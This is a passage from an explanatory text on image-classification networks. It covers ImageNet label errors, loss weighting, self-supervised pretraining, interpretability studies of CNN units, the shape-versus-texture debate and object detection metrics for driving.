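The label does not indicate which pixels matter. In the worked example, the averaging step gave every position the same 0.0888, whether or not it lay on the object. The updates caused by the background tend to cancel out over many pictures only if the background varies independently of the label, so a background that usually appears with the label keeps its influence.

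*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators in the original ImageNet procedure only had to confirm or reject one proposed label. Where several labels would fit, the choice typically came from the search query that had found the image, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). If a network names another object that is in the picture, the loss still treats that as a mistake.

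### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program first flagged items whose labels looked suspect given a trained model's predictions. Five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, or each of a sample in the largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

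They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average. The rates for image datasets ranged from 0.15 per cent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12 per cent in QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, the program flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, and the workers rejected the labels of 2,916, or 5.83 per cent of the set. Most workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these. The rest showed both classes, showed neither, or divided the workers. These rates are minimums because nobody checked the images that the program hadn't flagged.

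Volkov and colleagues checked the whole ImageNet validation set with seven annotators they had trained, and found that about 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, including the 3.8 per cent of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a layman as the Saharan species. The team confirmed which snake it was by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

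They also found more than one valid label for 33.3 per cent of the images. Four earlier efforts put the share between 11.0 and 21.6 per cent. The estimates differ partly because of what they count, so there is probably no single correct figure. The team first asked annotators to label every visible object, but found that the result depended on how far each person zoomed in, and changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing.

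Wrong labels in a test set affect the score, and networks also learn the errors when the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks did better than smaller ones on the mislabelled images when scored against the original, wrong labels, but worse when scored against the corrected ones. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of networks on ImageNet as a whole. But if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 per cent, an 18-layer ResNet would overtake a 50-layer one on the corrected labels, and anyone choosing by the original labels would pick the less accurate network.

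Results with the new ImageNet labels support this. Measured against them, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that takes both text and images, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, while that of EVA-02, a network trained with supervision, stayed at about 91 per cent. Where an image had a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-5.4 matched the new label 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent. This is probably because EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its errors. Part of the difference may come from the relabelling, because annotators could see suggestions from models like GPT-5.4 in the final round of checks.

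### Equal weight for unequal mistakes

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax value of the correct class. Any feature that raises this value lowers the loss, even a feature that just tends to appear beside the object (a shortcut).

The loss also doesn't depend on which wrong class got the higher value. Suppose the three classes in the example are "plastic bag", "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the label is "pedestrian". The loss is 1.41, and it would stay the same if the values for "plastic bag" and "cyclist" were swapped, though a car should slow down for a cyclist and can usually drive over a bag. The loss is also 1.41 for a bag that gets only 0.245 for "plastic bag", even though in the braking example hitting a pedestrian was 1,000 times worse than braking for a bag.

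The network also learns rare cases less well because they have little effect on the filters. If one training picture in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road and each batch has 256 pictures, only about one batch in 40 will contain such a picture, and its gradient will be one of the 256 averaged in that batch.

Engineers can give some classes more weight by multiplying their loss. Suppose a certain kind of shape is a pedestrian in a fraction q of cases and otherwise a bag, and pedestrians get a weight of w. The average loss is then lowest when the network's value for "pedestrian" is

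p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Without extra weight (w = 1), this is q. With w = 1,000 and q = 0.05, it is 0.98, so the best possible network would output 98 per cent for a shape that is a pedestrian one time in twenty. If the braking rule used the network's output, it would count the harm of a collision twice, and the car would brake for anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being a pedestrian.

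A cleaner approach is to weight all errors equally in training and account for the harm each could cause when choosing an action. But this works only if the softmax values are close to the true frequencies, including for rare objects, which is hard to achieve with few training examples. Weighting the loss by class does not distinguish a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist from one mistaken for a bag. That requires a separate penalty for each pair of true and predicted classes.

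### Filters learned without labels

For years, the standard way to build a vision system was to take a network trained on ImageNet's labels and adapt it to the task, as *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes. Self-supervised pretraining replaces those labels with a task that a program can generate from the images.

DINOv3, from Meta, is a prominent example. The program cuts two large and eight small crops from each picture and gives them to two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. Each copy uses softmax to sort its crop into unnamed categories. The student's loss is the cross-entropy between its values for one crop and the teacher's values for another crop of the same picture. If the student's values are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the teacher's are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the error signal is the difference, (0.565, −0.555, −0.010), up to a constant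 factor. Backpropagation proceeds as before, but only in the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

Two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same answer for every picture. To prevent this, the program adjusts the teacher's outputs to spread them over the categories. In a second task, some patches are hidden from the student, and it has to predict the teacher's output for them.

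In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 6.7 billion weights in this way, mostly on unlabelled web images. They then froze it and used ImageNet's labels to train a single layer of about 4 million weights on top. The resulting model scored 88.4 per cent on ImageNet, while the best supervised network in their comparison scored 89.5 per cent under a slightly different procedure. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult pictures, DINOv3 scored 79.0 per cent and the supervised network 74.3. They also trained smaller ConvNeXt networks to imitate the large transformer, so CNNs can get their filters this way too.

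This means that correcting errors against labels can produce the filters, but isn't necessary. A network can learn from the pictures most of what it needs to tell objects apart, and it needs labels mainly to attach names at the end.

People still influence the result. Lao argues that choosing the pictures is a kind of supervision, since photographers put the object in the middle and dataset builders decide which photographs to keep. A program selected DINOv3's main collection of 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion Instagram pictures by grouping similar images and sampling evenly from the groups. One training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet pictures, without their labels. In a shorter test run, a model trained on the team's selected mixture scored 87.2 per cent on ImageNet, against 84.8 for one trained on the unselected pool. The gap was much larger for recognising plant and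 animal species, at 87.0 against 70.1 per cent.

More recently, researchers have also tried to supply the outlines that labels lack. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the teacher network predict where boundaries run in a picture, hid the patches containing them and trained the student network to reconstruct the boundaries from the surroundings, all without hand-drawn outlines. Their one-billion-weight network, LingBot-Vision, estimated distances in indoor scenes more accurately than the much larger DINOv3.

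*Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compared networks on assigning a class to every pixel in outdoor scenes of the kind a vehicle encounters. A DINOv3 model with 840 million weights, pretrained without labels, scored 74.68 per cent, while a supervised model with 3 billion weights scored 66.05 per cent. The two also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to training without labels.

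## What the trained filters detect

Training adjusts filters only to lower the loss and doesn't require any of them to detect an edge, a wheel or a car. The usual account is that they still come to detect edges in early layers, parts in later ones and objects in the last. To test this, researchers have to find out what the units in each layer respond to, where a unit is one filter together with the feature map it produces.

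### Tracing a response back to the pixels

A first-layer filter has one weight for each pixel and colour it covers, so its weights can be displayed as a small picture. The worked example's filter, with −1, 0, 1 in each row, appears as a black, a grey and a white stripe. Trained first-layer filters often look like soft stripes at various angles and respond to edges. But this depends on the network's design. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a CNN without pooling layers in which such stripes appeared only in the third layer.

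Filters in later layers apply to feature maps instead of colours, so painting their weights shows little. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the responses back to the pixels instead. They trained a network much like AlexNet and ran ImageNet's validation pictures through it. To examine one strong response, they set all the other numbers in that layer to zero and then reversed the network's steps:

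1. *Pooling.* On the way up, the program records where the largest number in each block was. If the block 1, 7, 3, 2 gave 7, the way back gives 0, 7, 0, 0.
2. *ReLU.* Negative numbers become zero, as on the way up.
3. *Convolution.* The same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread each number back over the patch it came from.

Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a picture of whatever in the photograph caused the response. Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of each unit they examined. Units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and some in the third to mesh patterns or text. They found units that responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth layer, and to keyboards and dogs in many poses in the fifth. The projections showed that one fifth-layer unit responded to the grass in the background of its nine photographs,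 which had seemed to have nothing in common.

This looks like the ladder, but the nine strongest responses reveal little about the many weaker ones. Each projection reuses the positions recorded from a photograph, so it always resembles a piece of that photograph. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) adds that the people who developed the method typically interpret the results by eye.

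Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across a few photographs and recorded how the network's classification changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the classification became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. Knowing what a unit detects is therefore not enough to show what the classification depends on.

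### Scoring units against labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They assembled pictures in which the pixels carry labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, a program keeps the highest 0.5 per cent of its responses and marks where they fall in the pictures. It then compares the marked area with the area of each concept:

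score = area in both / area in either

with both areas summed over all the pictures. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar. If the two areas are the same size, an overlap of about 8 per cent is enough.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth, which agrees with the ladder. However, the program's labels were less reliable in early layers. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the program's labels in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first. Some labels also left a unit's place on the ladder unclear. People described one fourth-layer unit as detecting windows, while the program matched it to a chequered texture.

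The group also tested whether single units are meaningful. They replaced the outputs of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them (a rotation). This loses no information, since the next layer could undo the mixing and give the same answers. But the number of different concepts that the units matched fell by 80 per cent. So training tends to align single units with concepts that people have words for, but a network can be just as accurate without this alignment. The method also can't detect concepts missing from its list, such as patterns that networks use but people don't notice.

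### Curves and cars in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also studied the connections between units. Their Circuits project examined InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. One of their main tools is feature visualisation, which keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to change the pixels so that a unit's output rises.

The edge filter from the worked example shows how this works. If every pixel in a 3 × 3 patch starts at 0.5, the filter's output is 0. The output changes with each pixel at a rate equal to the weight on that pixel, so each step adds 0.1 times the weight to the pixel. The first step lowers the left-hand column to 0.4 and raises the right-hand column to 0.6, which gives an output of 0.6. After five steps the columns are 0, 0.5 and 1, which form the edge that the filter detects, and the output is 3. For a unit in a later layer, the program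 starts from random noise and needs many more steps.

Some units in an early layer of InceptionV1 produce curves when treated this way, each at its own angle. Many researchers doubted that such units really detect what they seem to, so a follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, reports several further tests, concentrating on one unit. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves at the right angle. Weak responses are far more common, and many came from pictures that Cammarata had not classed as curves. Weighted by the strength of the response, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output. The article attributes the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy pictures. The unit also responded strongly to artificial curves at its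 preferred angle, whatever their colour, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could alter the response a great deal.

The weights provide stronger evidence. A full curve detector has positive weights from smaller curve detectors in the previous layer, and these weights are arranged along a curve. The group then set the weights of a new network by hand using the same scheme, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that the new network's units respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do. This makes the explanation hard to dismiss as wishful interpretation.

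In a later layer, Olah and colleagues found a car detector that draws on earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels. A filter has a separate weight for each position it covers, so it can respond more strongly to windows above wheels than to the same parts in another order. The network also has separate units for dogs' heads facing left and right, and a later unit combines them. The researchers read these middle and upper levels of the hierarchy directly from the weights, but they selected the examples from a single network after thousands of hours of study. Finding a car detector also doesn't show how much the network's final answer depends on it.

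### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units have no single meaning, and Olah and colleagues call these polysemantic. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation for this unit produces whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so the unit isn't detecting something that cats and cars share.

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* suggests that some units respond to several unrelated things because the network may have too few units. A network can represent more things than it has units by spreading each thing over several of them, which the paper calls superposition. Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another to dogs and cars. The first unit alone then indicates a cat, the second alone a dog, and both together a car. Two units can therefore represent three kinds of object, but a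 picture of a cat and a dog also activates both units, so it looks like a car to the network. This works well as long as cats and dogs seldom appear together. Similarly, InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector in one layer but spreads the car over several units in the next.

A network is hard to inspect when its units each respond to several different features. If a unit that responds to five features feeds another that also responds to five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. An engineer who wants to check that a network recognises pedestrians for the right reasons can't simply look up the pedestrian unit and examine its weights.

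### Recognition from small patches

Even a unit that reliably responds to cars may be detecting a typical surface or a small part instead of a car's overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without using overall shape. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that no unit's receptive field was wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The resulting network, BagNet, scores each small patch for every class and averages the scores. The positions of the patches do not affect the result, so five separate wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

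With 17-pixel patches, BagNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6 per cent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93. The patches show that BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It recognises book jackets by their lettering and so confuses them with printed T-shirts.

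BagNet shows that a network can largely solve ImageNet without detecting whole objects, but it can't show what networks with wide receptive fields do. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested VGG-16, an older CNN with 16 layers of weights. They scrambled pictures to keep the local texture but destroy the overall shape, which made many of them very hard for people to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. When they covered several parts of a picture that were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 was nearly the sum of the effects of covering each part separately. In deeper networks the parts interacted more, so VGG-16 probably resembles BagNet more closely than ResNet-50 does.

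### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and CNNs classify objects by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using a program that transfers the style of one picture to another. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, and four CNNs classified the same images. The percentages below exclude the substantial share of answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

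| | Chose the shape (%) | Chose the texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The group then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape in 81 per cent of cases. The design of a CNN therefore doesn't force it to rely on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. However, networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures still classified mostly by texture with every design and training objective they tried.

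Geirhos and colleagues made a ResNet-50 rely on shape by training it only on repainted pictures, but it then named 60.2 per cent of normal ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.1 per cent for the standard version. Training on both kinds and then again on the normal ones raised this to 76.7 per cent. Training on repainted pictures also made the network more accurate on pictures with many kinds of noise or bad weather.

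### Objections to the cue-conflict test

For several years this experiment was the standard evidence that CNNs see texture where people see shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to its design:

- The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as contours.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
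- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The objection about contours depends partly on how "texture" is defined. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture of many bottles side by side counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. They used pictures of this kind as textures for some man-made objects.

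Direct evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on versions of the images with the background texture removed. The networks chose the shape much more often. Without any change to the networks, the increase was about as large as the increase from training on repainted pictures.

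Burgert and colleagues also argue that a preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network relies on either. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and they removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each scored on the unaltered pictures.

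| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
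| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The CLIP model here is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions, and it comes closest to people. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN that borrows from transformers. The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the 6 × 6 shuffle disrupted local shape than when the filter suppressed texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained under the 6 × 6 shuffle, so the weakness isn't fixed by its design.

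The comparison between texture and local shape is less reliable than the table suggests. Part of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent probably arises because the alterations differ in strength. By the group's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

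Both experiments still indicate that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale detail. In the 3 × 3 shuffle, each piece is about 75 pixels wide and can contain a whole wheel or face. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy with these parts in the wrong places, much as BagNet's results would suggest. But people kept 96.5 per cent, so the parts alone are usually enough to recognise the object, and the test can't show whether people or the network can use their arrangement.

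The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 networks trained on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour badly hurt most of the medical networks, as one might expect for skin lesions and stained tissue, but made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite images depended most on texture, since fields and residential areas have typical surface patterns but no typical outline. A hierarchy of features that ends in the shape of an object describes these networks poorly, and forcing them to use shape could make them worse.

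### Wolves and elephants from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a network cannot pass by looking at the parts alone. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of images, drawn from nine kinds of animal. Both images in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form one animal, such as a wolf, in the first image and a different animal, such as an elephant, in the second. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed for one pair in 81. A network that only added up evidence from the individual pieces would give the same answer for both images and score zero.

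The three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so small clues along the joins between pieces don't give the answer away. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6 per cent, so attention alone doesn't solve the problem. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with captions, scored 77.8 per cent. The two transformers are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.4 and 75.0 per cent, so comparing their ImageNet accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference.

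DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions, scored 61.1 per cent. Doshi and colleagues showed that it combines distant parts of the picture. When they restricted attention in one of its middle layers so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the score collapsed. When they blocked only those nearby patches, the score hardly changed. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the representations of two pictures made of the same pieces remained more alike up to the final layer than those of two different pictures of the same animal.

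Training methods that raise a network's preference for shape in the cue-conflict test, including training on repainted pictures, made little or no difference to its anagram score. They seem to make a network ignore texture without teaching it how parts fit together. However, the anagram set is small enough that a single pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points, and it is unusual in that every image is a generated painting of an animal. The best networks were both transformers and trained on very large datasets, so the test can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

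### Training for shape

Researchers are still trying to make CNNs use shape, often assuming that this improves them. Sawada and colleagues tried wider pooling windows, which helped with traffic signs and hurt with dog breeds. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet with its 3 × 3 filters spread out to span 7 × 7 pixels. It was more accurate than the ordinary version on silhouettes (95.0 against 92.9 per cent) and sketches (57.6 against 54.5 per cent), but less accurate on dog breeds (45.0 against 71.5 per cent), many of which have similar outlines, so the coat matters.

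Their main proposal is a way to predict when shape will help. A program smooths away the fine detail in each picture and measures how similar the result is to the original. Sketches score 0.999 out of 1, traffic signs 0.81 and dog breeds 0.70. They recommend the wider pooling windows only for datasets that score above 0.8. But in their own results, the wider windows lowered accuracy on two of the four datasets above 0.8, the sketches and a set of anime faces, while the spread-out filters improved accuracy on all four.

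In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) added terms to the loss that were meant to favour shape. Average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from 68.3 to at most 69.1 per cent, but they did not check whether the networks used shape more. A larger share of units encoding shape doesn't necessarily go with fewer errors. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) trained a small ResNet on pictures, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Early in training, the share of units encoding shape fell along with the test error, and then both rose. On a second dataset with more classes, the two were almost unrelated.

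### How far up the ladder the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that trained filters detect edges and curves. Stripe-like filters appear in many CNNs, though not always in the first layer, and researchers have traced the weights behind curve detection in InceptionV1 and rebuilt the mechanism. There is also good evidence that some units in AlexNet and InceptionV1 detect parts such as wheels and dogs' faces, though many others respond to a mix of features.

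Late layers still carry a good deal of texture information, so shape doesn't simply replace texture as the layers get deeper. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, used the correlations between feature maps in 12 CNNs to sort photographs of surfaces into groups. They compared the groups with 47 classes that people had named, such as "striped" and "woven". For most of the networks, the match was best in the deepest layer tested. Even there, the groups captured only about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify the human class, so "texture" in these networks is only partly what people mean by the word.

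The highest level of the hierarchy, where a network recognises an object by how its parts fit together, has the weakest support. InceptionV1 has units that combine parts into cars and dogs' heads, but ResNet-50 got both animals right in only 12 of the 72 anagram pairs. The hierarchy was meant to explain CNNs, but the best evidence for this level comes from transformers such as DINOv2 and SigLIP.

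## From one label to objects with positions

The networks described so far give one label for a whole picture. A street scene may contain a lorry, two pedestrians and a plastic bag, but softmax makes the scores for all classes add up to one. If "lorry" gets 0.9, the other classes share the remaining 0.1, even when a pedestrian is in plain view. The label also has no position, so a car relying on it couldn't tell a pedestrian on the pavement from one in its lane.

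A vehicle therefore needs a detector, which gives each object's position as well as its class. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) explain in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that driving decisions depend on a list of the surrounding objects with their positions, sizes, orientations and velocities. The car will not brake for a pedestrian missing from that list. A camera detector supplies part of the list by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in the image.

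### From feature maps to boxes

A typical CNN detector works in four steps:

1. *Backbone.* A CNN such as ResNet-50, without its final classification layer, turns the picture into feature maps. It runs once per picture, and all the later steps share its maps.
2. *Candidate boxes.* At every position in the maps, a small convolutional layer scores several boxes of preset shapes for whether they contain an object.
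3. *Class and correction.* For each promising candidate, further layers compute a score for every class and for "background", plus four numbers that correct the box.
4. *Duplicate removal.* Several candidates usually end up on the same object, so a program deletes all but the best.

The four corrections move the centre (x, y) of a box and change its width w and height h:

- new x = x + dx × w
- new y = y + dy × h
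- new w = w × e^dw
- new h = h × e^dh

For example, a candidate box might be centred on (116, 104), 50 pixels wide and 80 tall, with corrections of 0.08, −0.05, −0.223 and 0.223. The new centre is (120, 100), the width is 50 × 0.8 = 40 and the height is 80 × 1.25 = 100. The box now runs from 100 to 140 horizontally and from 50 to 150 vertically.

Training requires people to draw a box around each object as well as name it. The loss adds a penalty for badly placed boxes to the cross-entropy for the class, and backpropagation carries gradients from both terms back to the shared filters.

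### Intersection over union

The training program also has to decide which candidates count as the pedestrian. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Suppose the corrected box above is exactly the one an annotator drew. The original candidate ran from 91 to 141 across and from 64 to 144 down.

- overlap: 40 × 80 = 3,200
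- area of each box: 50 × 80 = 4,000 and 40 × 100 = 4,000
- area inside at least one: 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800
- IoU: 3,200 / 4,800 = 0.67

Tests commonly accept a detection if its IoU with the annotator's box exceeds 0.5. This is lenient, since a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass.

### Two pedestrians and one box

Duplicate removal, or non-maximum suppression, uses the same measure. The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and the detector produces four boxes, each with its top edge at 50 and its bottom edge at 150.

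| Box | Left and right edges | Score | Person in the box | IoU with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 140 | 0.95 | Front pedestrian | – |
| B | 102, 142 | 0.90 | Front pedestrian again | 0.90 |
| C | 110, 150 | 0.80 | Second pedestrian | 0.60 |
| D | 88, 128 | 0.60 | Front pedestrian, badly placed | 0.54 |

With a limit of 0.5, the program keeps A and deletes the other three. B and D were duplicates, but C was a second person. Raising the limit to 0.65 keeps both C and D, so the car's list now has a third pedestrian who doesn't exist. No limit gives the right result here, because the duplicate D overlaps A less than C does.

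The car would probably brake for the front pedestrian anyway. The error matters more if that person stops at the kerb and the one behind walks on, because the second box appears only once the two have moved far enough apart.

Measured distances can help remove duplicate detections. Deniz and Koçyiğit use a laser scanner (lidar) to compare detections by their position on the ground, where two people who overlap in the picture can still be clearly apart. They merge detections of vehicles of the same class within 2 metres of each other, but detections of pedestrians only within 0.5 metres, because pedestrians can stand closer together than cars can park.

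### From R-CNN to DETR

R-CNN (2014) was slow because it ran a CNN separately on each of about 2,000 candidate regions per picture. Its successors, Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN (both 2015), introduced the shared backbone and the learned candidates. YOLO ("You Only Look Once", 2015) dropped the separate candidate stage and predicted boxes and classes in one pass. According to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), one-stage detectors like YOLO are generally faster but less accurate than two-stage ones. DETR (2020) uses a transformer with a fixed number of learned queries. Each query draws information from the whole picture and outputs one box or none. Training pairs each labelled object with a single query, so a second box on the same object counts as an error. DETR therefore learns to avoid duplicates and needs no separate step to delete them.

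### Misses and false alarms

Every box has a confidence score, and the car's software ignores boxes below some threshold. Two measures describe the result:

- precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported
- recall = objects found / all objects present

The miss rate is one minus the recall. Suppose a set of pictures contains ten pedestrians:

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
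|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 30 | 90 |

When the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.1, the detector finds one more pedestrian but raises 19 more false alarms. With the losses in the earlier braking example, 1,000 for a collision and 1 for needless braking, the lower threshold is the better choice. If duplicate removal deleted the tenth pedestrian's box, though, no change of threshold will recover it.

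Researchers usually report average precision (AP), which averages precision over all levels of recall, or its mean over the classes (mAP). Neither measure requires choosing a score threshold, but a car has to use one to decide which boxes to keep. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291, for about 122,000 labelled objects. AP still improved, by 0.067 for pedestrians and 0.010 for cars on a scale from 0 to 1, because extra false alarms with low scores hardly reduce it. Their system can tolerate a low threshold better than most, since it discards any box in which the lidar measured fewer than three usable points.

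### Objects outside the list

A conventional detector can only report the classes on its training list. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has ten classes: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone and barrier. A detector trained on them has no class for a mattress, so it either labels a mattress in the road as one of the ten, perhaps "barrier", or treats it as background.

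Training makes the second outcome more likely. Candidates that don't overlap a labelled object count as background, so the loss penalises the network for reporting a mattress that nobody labelled in a training picture. The test can also penalise such detections. Police vehicles are not on the nuScenes list, so a well-placed box around one counts as a false alarm.

*Semantic-Drive* (2025) gives an example of each outcome. Detectors often label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian or cyclist, and driving software often filters out a dumpster as background. Mislabelling the wheelchair user may do little harm if the car brakes for all people, although it could cause the car to mispredict how that person will move. Treating a dumpster in the lane as background could cause a collision.

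### Detectors that take words

Newer detectors accept the class as text. In Meta's SAM 3, the user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model outlines every matching object. The model is based on the DETR design (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). An image encoder processes the picture, a text encoder processes the phrase, and attention layers then mix information from the phrase into the image features. Each query proposes an object and gives a score for whether it matches the phrase. A separate part of the model estimates how likely the concept is to appear anywhere in the picture, and each object's final score is its query's score multiplied by this estimate. For example, a query score of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.05 give a final score of 0.04.

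Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on phrases and pictures that three people had each annotated. Their measure multiplies the quality of the outlines by how reliably the model decides whether the concept is present, and counts only detections with a confidence above 0.5. SAM 3 scored 54.1, the best earlier model 24.6 and people 72.8. In shorter training runs, adding phrases for things that were absent but easily confused with the contents of the picture raised the score for deciding whether a concept is present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

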